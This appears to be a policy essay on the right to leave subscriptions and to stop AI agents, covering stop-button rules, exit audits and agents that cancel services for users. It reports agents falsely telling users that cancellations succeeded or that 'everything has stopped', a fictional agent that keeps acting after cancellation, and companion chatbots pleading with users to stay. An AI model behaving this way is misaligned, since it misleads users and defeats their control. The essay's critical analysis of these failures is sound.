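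No regulator seems to have brought a case over a chatbot pleading with users to stay. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from engagement, but it did not accuse them of wrongdoing. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. If the states win, their case will show that general consumer law can apply to what a chatbot says, which would make a case over pleading easier to bring.

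### Who has the right to halt an AI system?

The AI Act's strongest rule on stopping AI systems is Article 14, which covers "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in recruitment, credit decisions and education, as well as safety components of products such as machinery. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it and, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

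The right to press the stop button belongs to whoever oversees the system for the "deployer", the organisation or professional using it. If Ruth buys software to rank job applicants for her business, she is the deployer. The supplier has to give her a way to halt the software, and she has to assign someone competent to oversee it. Applicants who think the software is treating them unfairly have no right to stop it. They may be entitled to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, but only after it has been made.

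Summarising mail for Ruth's morning briefing and sending invitations to her clients aren't high-risk uses, so Article 14 doesn't require OpenAI to give her a stop button for either. That limit makes sense if the act's purpose is to prevent serious harm, since a wrong date rarely causes any. But it leaves most personal agents outside the EU's main legal duty to make AI stoppable.

Even for high-risk systems, the duty doesn't apply yet. The EU planned to apply most of these rules from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. After that, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

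Article 14 also doesn't specify how completely a system has to stop. A recruitment agent could reach a "safe state" by sending no more rejections, even if it had already sent them to 60 applicants by mistake. Regulators could interpret "safe" to cover work that helper agents or outside services still have in progress. If they don't, a supplier might comply with a button that stops the main program but leaves the helper agents running.

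## Which policies would best protect the ability to leave?

The best policy depends on why people fail to leave. A reminder can help someone who has forgotten she is paying, but a clearer cancel button can't, and neither helps someone whose agent ignores the stop button.

| Why people fail to leave | Policy that addresses it | How a company might get round it | Cost to people who want to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
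| The company obstructs them | Leaving must be as easy as joining | Move the pressure from the cancellation page to a chatbot | A few accidental cancellations |
| They aren't paying attention | Reminders, or renewals that need a "yes" | Hide the reminder among marketing emails | Losing the service if they miss the question |
| The control is missing | A standard stop button that is always visible | Label a pause as a stop | A few accidental stops |
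| The control exists but doesn't work | Independent tests | Treat the tester's account better than others | Slightly higher prices |
| Bad exits are profitable | Refunds and fines | Make customers prove they tried to leave | Higher prices, if the company relied on the income |

For ordinary subscriptions, asking inactive customers whether they want to continue would probably save people the most money, and refunds would give companies a reason to obey the other rules. For AI agents, an independently tested stop button matters more, because an agent can do damage long before the next bill. It is worth requiring both to be as easy to leave as to join, because this costs honest companies little.

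### Asking people who have stopped using a service

Requiring subscribers to choose every six months whether to renew would remove about half of the extra revenue from inertia, but it would also interrupt every satisfied customer twice a year. Einav and colleagues suggest a narrower rule for digital services that would require fresh consent only from customers whose accounts had been dormant for some time. They couldn't simulate it, because their card records don't show how much people used each service.

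In the earlier example, Ruth lost interest in a $20-a-month service and spent an average of $91 on unwanted payments. By a rough calculation, if the company had to ask her after two months without use whether she wanted to continue, she would make at most two unwanted payments, and an average of 1.5, or $30. Asking every six months would work about as well, but every subscriber would have to answer, including those who still use the service.

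A monthly reminder would match this only if it raised Ruth's chance of cancelling before each charge from 18% to about 40%. There is little evidence on whether reminders can do that. British Columbia already requires companies to send a reminder before renewing subscription contracts longer than 60 days. According to Consumer Protection BC's *Subscription contracts*, the company must send it 30 to 60 days before renewal and explain how to cancel. A good reminder would also state what the customer has paid so far. In a survey that Einav and colleagues cite, nearly 90% of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions, and the average person spent more than three times their first guess.

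If the law ended unused subscriptions whenever customers didn't answer an email, companies would have a strong interest in how it defined "use". An agent that prepares a briefing every morning makes an account look active even if nobody has read the briefing for a year, so the law should count only what a person does. The rule would also suit some services badly. Someone who pays for online backup may not open it for years, and might find out only after her laptop died that her plan had ended because she missed an email. For services like this, it would be safer to send a reminder and keep the plan running.

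### Making a bad exit expensive

New York City fines companies per person, up to $3,500 for repeated violations, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *No, Stop, Cancel, Unsubscribe*. Suppose a bad cancellation page leads 1,000 New Yorkers to pay an extra $68 each, as in the earlier estimate for Amazon Prime, so the company gains $68,000. If the city treats each customer as a separate violation, the company owes about $3.5 million in fines and must also refund the charges. Obstructing cancellation then loses money on average if the chance of punishment is above 2%. Customers can't sue under the rule, so that chance depends on how many cases the city brings.

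Other American authorities have brought cases under older laws. *Automatic Renewals and Risks* (2025) lists a $7.5 million settlement between California prosecutors and the meal-kit company HelloFresh over allegedly unauthorised charges to customers. It also describes New York's settlements with two gym companies, one of which had allegedly made members cancel in person. These cases show that companies can end up paying for bad practices, but not whether the settlements led competitors to change theirs.

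Refunds help less if customers have to prove that they tried to leave. In British Columbia, a company must pay any refund due within 15 days, but the regulator advises customers to cancel in a way that gives proof of delivery, such as email or registered mail. A law could instead rely on the company's own records and require an automatic refund for anyone who opened the cancellation page, didn't finish and never used the service again. A few people who had changed their minds about cancelling would get money back for a service they hadn't used, but that is acceptable because everyone else would be spared the paperwork.

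### What would an exit audit measure?

A law requiring a stop button should define "stop" by its result, because a company could label a button "stop" even if it doesn't end the agent's work. The agent should stop taking new actions within a set number of seconds, no schedule should restart the work, and the screen should list anything still in progress. Someone also has to check that the button does this. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents they studied and no information about it for 23, and even the documented tests may not have covered stopping.

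Checking needn't cost much. Sheil and colleagues spent €413 on their 67 news subscriptions and about two person-months recording and coding the results. They measured difficulty by counting clicks, which they admit may not fully capture it. An audit of an AI product also has to measure what happens after the user's last click.

Suppose an auditor tests Valet, a fictional agent that handles email and bookings for $30 a month. She recruits 100 people of different ages and abilities and gives each a test inbox and a virtual payment card. They tell Valet to send 60 emails to addresses she controls and to answer new messages at eight every morning. At noon, while Valet is still sending the emails, they press "Stop" and then try to cancel the subscription.

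| Measure | Pass mark | Valet's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to leave against steps to join | No more to leave | 4 to join, 4 to leave | Pass |
| Time from "Stop" to the last email | 10 seconds | 8 seconds at most | Pass |
| Share of attempts to cancel that succeed | 90% | 96% | Pass |
| Residual activity after one hour | None | None | Pass |
| Residual activity after one day | None | The morning job ran in all 96 cancelled accounts | Fail |
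| What Valet says after the request to leave | True, with no plea to stay | "Everything has stopped" | Fail |

Valet fails because cancelling moves customers to its free plan, which includes one scheduled job a day. At eight the next morning, the agent opens their inboxes and replies to people. The cancellation page hides nothing. A regulator who only counted clicks would have approved it, and an audit that ended after an hour would have missed the problem.

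Valet passed four of six measures, so an average score would make it look mediocre when it is unsafe to leave. A product should have to pass every measure. The auditor should also keep the virtual cards open for another billing cycle, since a day is too short to show whether the charges have stopped.

If an audit found no residual activity in 100 accounts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. For a company that a million people leave each year, that would be up to 30,000 people, so auditors of large companies should also inspect the companies' logs. A company might also recognise test accounts and treat them well. Auditors could make the accounts harder to recognise by recruiting existing customers who already want to leave.

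AI agents could do some of the checking. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) sent an agent to 456 data brokers' websites to work through the forms for requesting personal data, without submitting them. On the 100 sites that people also examined, the agent was right 97% of the time about whether a site added unnecessary steps, but it found only 40% of the cases of hidden information. It also reported completing 95% of those 100 forms, when the true figure was 87%. Such an agent could cheaply screen thousands of cancellation pages for extra steps, but a person should check the results before anyone is fined.

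### Can an agent cancel for the customer?

Some people already use services such as Rocket Money to help them leave, and others go to their bank. Mastercard attributes a quarter of its chargebacks, in which a customer disputes a payment through her bank, to subscriptions that people were trying to cancel or had forgotten. The bank then blocks the company from charging her. The company doesn't have to cooperate, but the block makes rejoining harder and may not end the contract. Mastercard calls such disputes a form of "friendly fraud", which seems harsh on customers who couldn't find a way to cancel.

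An AI agent could go through the cancellation process for the user without getting tired, even if there were six screens of offers. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 AI models that anyone can download. Each tried to cancel subscriptions on a simulated website that used guilt-inducing wording, a discount, an offer to pause and an exit survey. Nine of the models succeeded every time.

When one sentence in the user's instructions ruled out offers in advance, agents accepted none in 1,343 obstructed attempts. Without that sentence, they accepted a discount or a pause in 168 of 1,343 attempts, about one in eight. Four models accounted for all 168, and one of them accepted every time. Some customers would want a discount, so accepting one isn't necessarily wrong, but the agent should ask first.

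False reports are a worse problem. The agent failed to cancel in 440 obstructed attempts, and in 184 of those it told the user that it had succeeded. A user who believes her subscription is cancelled has no reason to try again, so she may keep paying for longer than if she had never used an agent. The smallest model produced 108 of the 184 false reports, and Liu didn't test the leading commercial models, which may do much better. A simple remedy is for every agent to show the user the company's confirmation, or tell her if there isn't one.

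Real websites use tricks that Liu's didn't. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* that agents fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on average. A later defence called Veer, described in *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), cut an agent's failure rate on pages with several dark patterns from 54% to 15%, while the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 66% to 72%. But companies would presumably design new tricks once many of their customers used agents.

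People who use a service to cancel their subscriptions depend on one more company, which may need access to their bank account, email and passwords. In a complaint to a US regulator, EPIC (2022) alleged that Rocket Money had used customers' credit reports to market its own products. EPIC also quoted a privacy policy that allowed Rocket Money to share personal data with other companies for their marketing. Cancellation services often charge by subscription themselves, so people trying to escape unwanted charges could easily end up with another subscription.

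An agent may also have a conflict of interest. OpenAI has no obvious reason to object if Ruth asks ChatGPT to cancel her companion app, but it loses a customer if she asks ChatGPT to cancel her ChatGPT subscription. An exit audit could compare how an agent handles requests to cancel its own maker's product and a rival's.

### Can companies keep cancelling agents out?

A company could block agents from its website, and the main legal dispute over this is about shopping. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because the assistant in its Comet browser was using customers' Amazon accounts to buy things for them. A district court barred the assistant from those accounts in March 2026, but a federal appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. The judges reasoned that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon's anti-hacking claim against Perplexity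 would probably fail. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down another attempt by Amazon in September.

The ruling may not protect every agent. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), it mattered that Comet works through the customer's own computer. The browser sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon directly. An agent that runs on its maker's servers, like the one that writes Ruth's briefings, might lose a similar case.

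Companies can also ban agents in their terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, describes a narrow decision that leaves other legal claims open. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carries the article, adds that Amazon might now have claims against the users themselves. Customers who are leaving anyway have little to fear from a threat to close their accounts, unless those accounts also hold their photographs or films they have bought.

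Websites can most easily block agents that identify themselves. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, seven published stable identifiers that websites could check, while six made their traffic look like an ordinary Chrome browser's. Ordinary security measures can also stop agents. In the test by Sun and colleagues, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots) and similar barriers caused failures on roughly one website in 20, about a quarter of all failures.

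Websites have good reasons to screen automated visitors, which may be trying to break into accounts, but they also have commercial reasons. Amazon argued that it must filter out false ad views from AI traffic before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

A narrow right to cancel through an agent would avoid most of these objections. The law could require companies that sell subscriptions to accept a standard cancellation message from any agent that identifies itself and shows the customer's permission. The agent wouldn't need her password or see any advertisements, and the company could still block agents from the rest of its site. To guard against fraud, the company would email the customer at once, and the charges would stop unless she reversed the cancellation within a few days.

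### When should stopping take time?

Some tasks are dangerous to leave half done. Suppose Ruth's agent is switching her to a cheaper car insurer and has cancelled the old policy but not yet bought the new one. If it stops instantly, she is uninsured. Or suppose it has paid for train tickets but not confirmed the seats. In both cases, the agent should start nothing new, tell her exactly what is unfinished, and offer to complete or reverse it. If it can't tell whether a payment went through, it should ask her before trying again, because a second attempt could charge her twice.

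Companies could abuse an exception like this by calling every task delicate. They should have to list in advance the kinds of steps that may continue after a stop, set a time limit for each, and let the user overrule the exception. Sending 130 more invitations with the wrong date wouldn't qualify, because the clients who haven't received one are better off without it.

Losing a companion suddenly can also hurt, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. When a company withdraws a companion, it should give users notice and let them save their conversations. A user who decides to leave has chosen the moment herself, so the company has much less reason to delay and should end her charges and notifications at once. If she relies on the companion and would rather leave gradually, the company could let her choose a date when the chats stop automatically. It could also keep her old conversations readable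 for 30 days in case she regrets deleting them. The companion can say goodbye, and direct her to help if she has talked about suicide, but it shouldn't use the extra time to ask her to stay.

A safe wind-down finishes without further action from the customer, and the company earns nothing from the delay, whereas an obstructive process keeps charging customers who do nothing more after asking to leave. An auditor can tell the two apart by asking to leave, ignoring every later message, and checking the account and payment card a month later.
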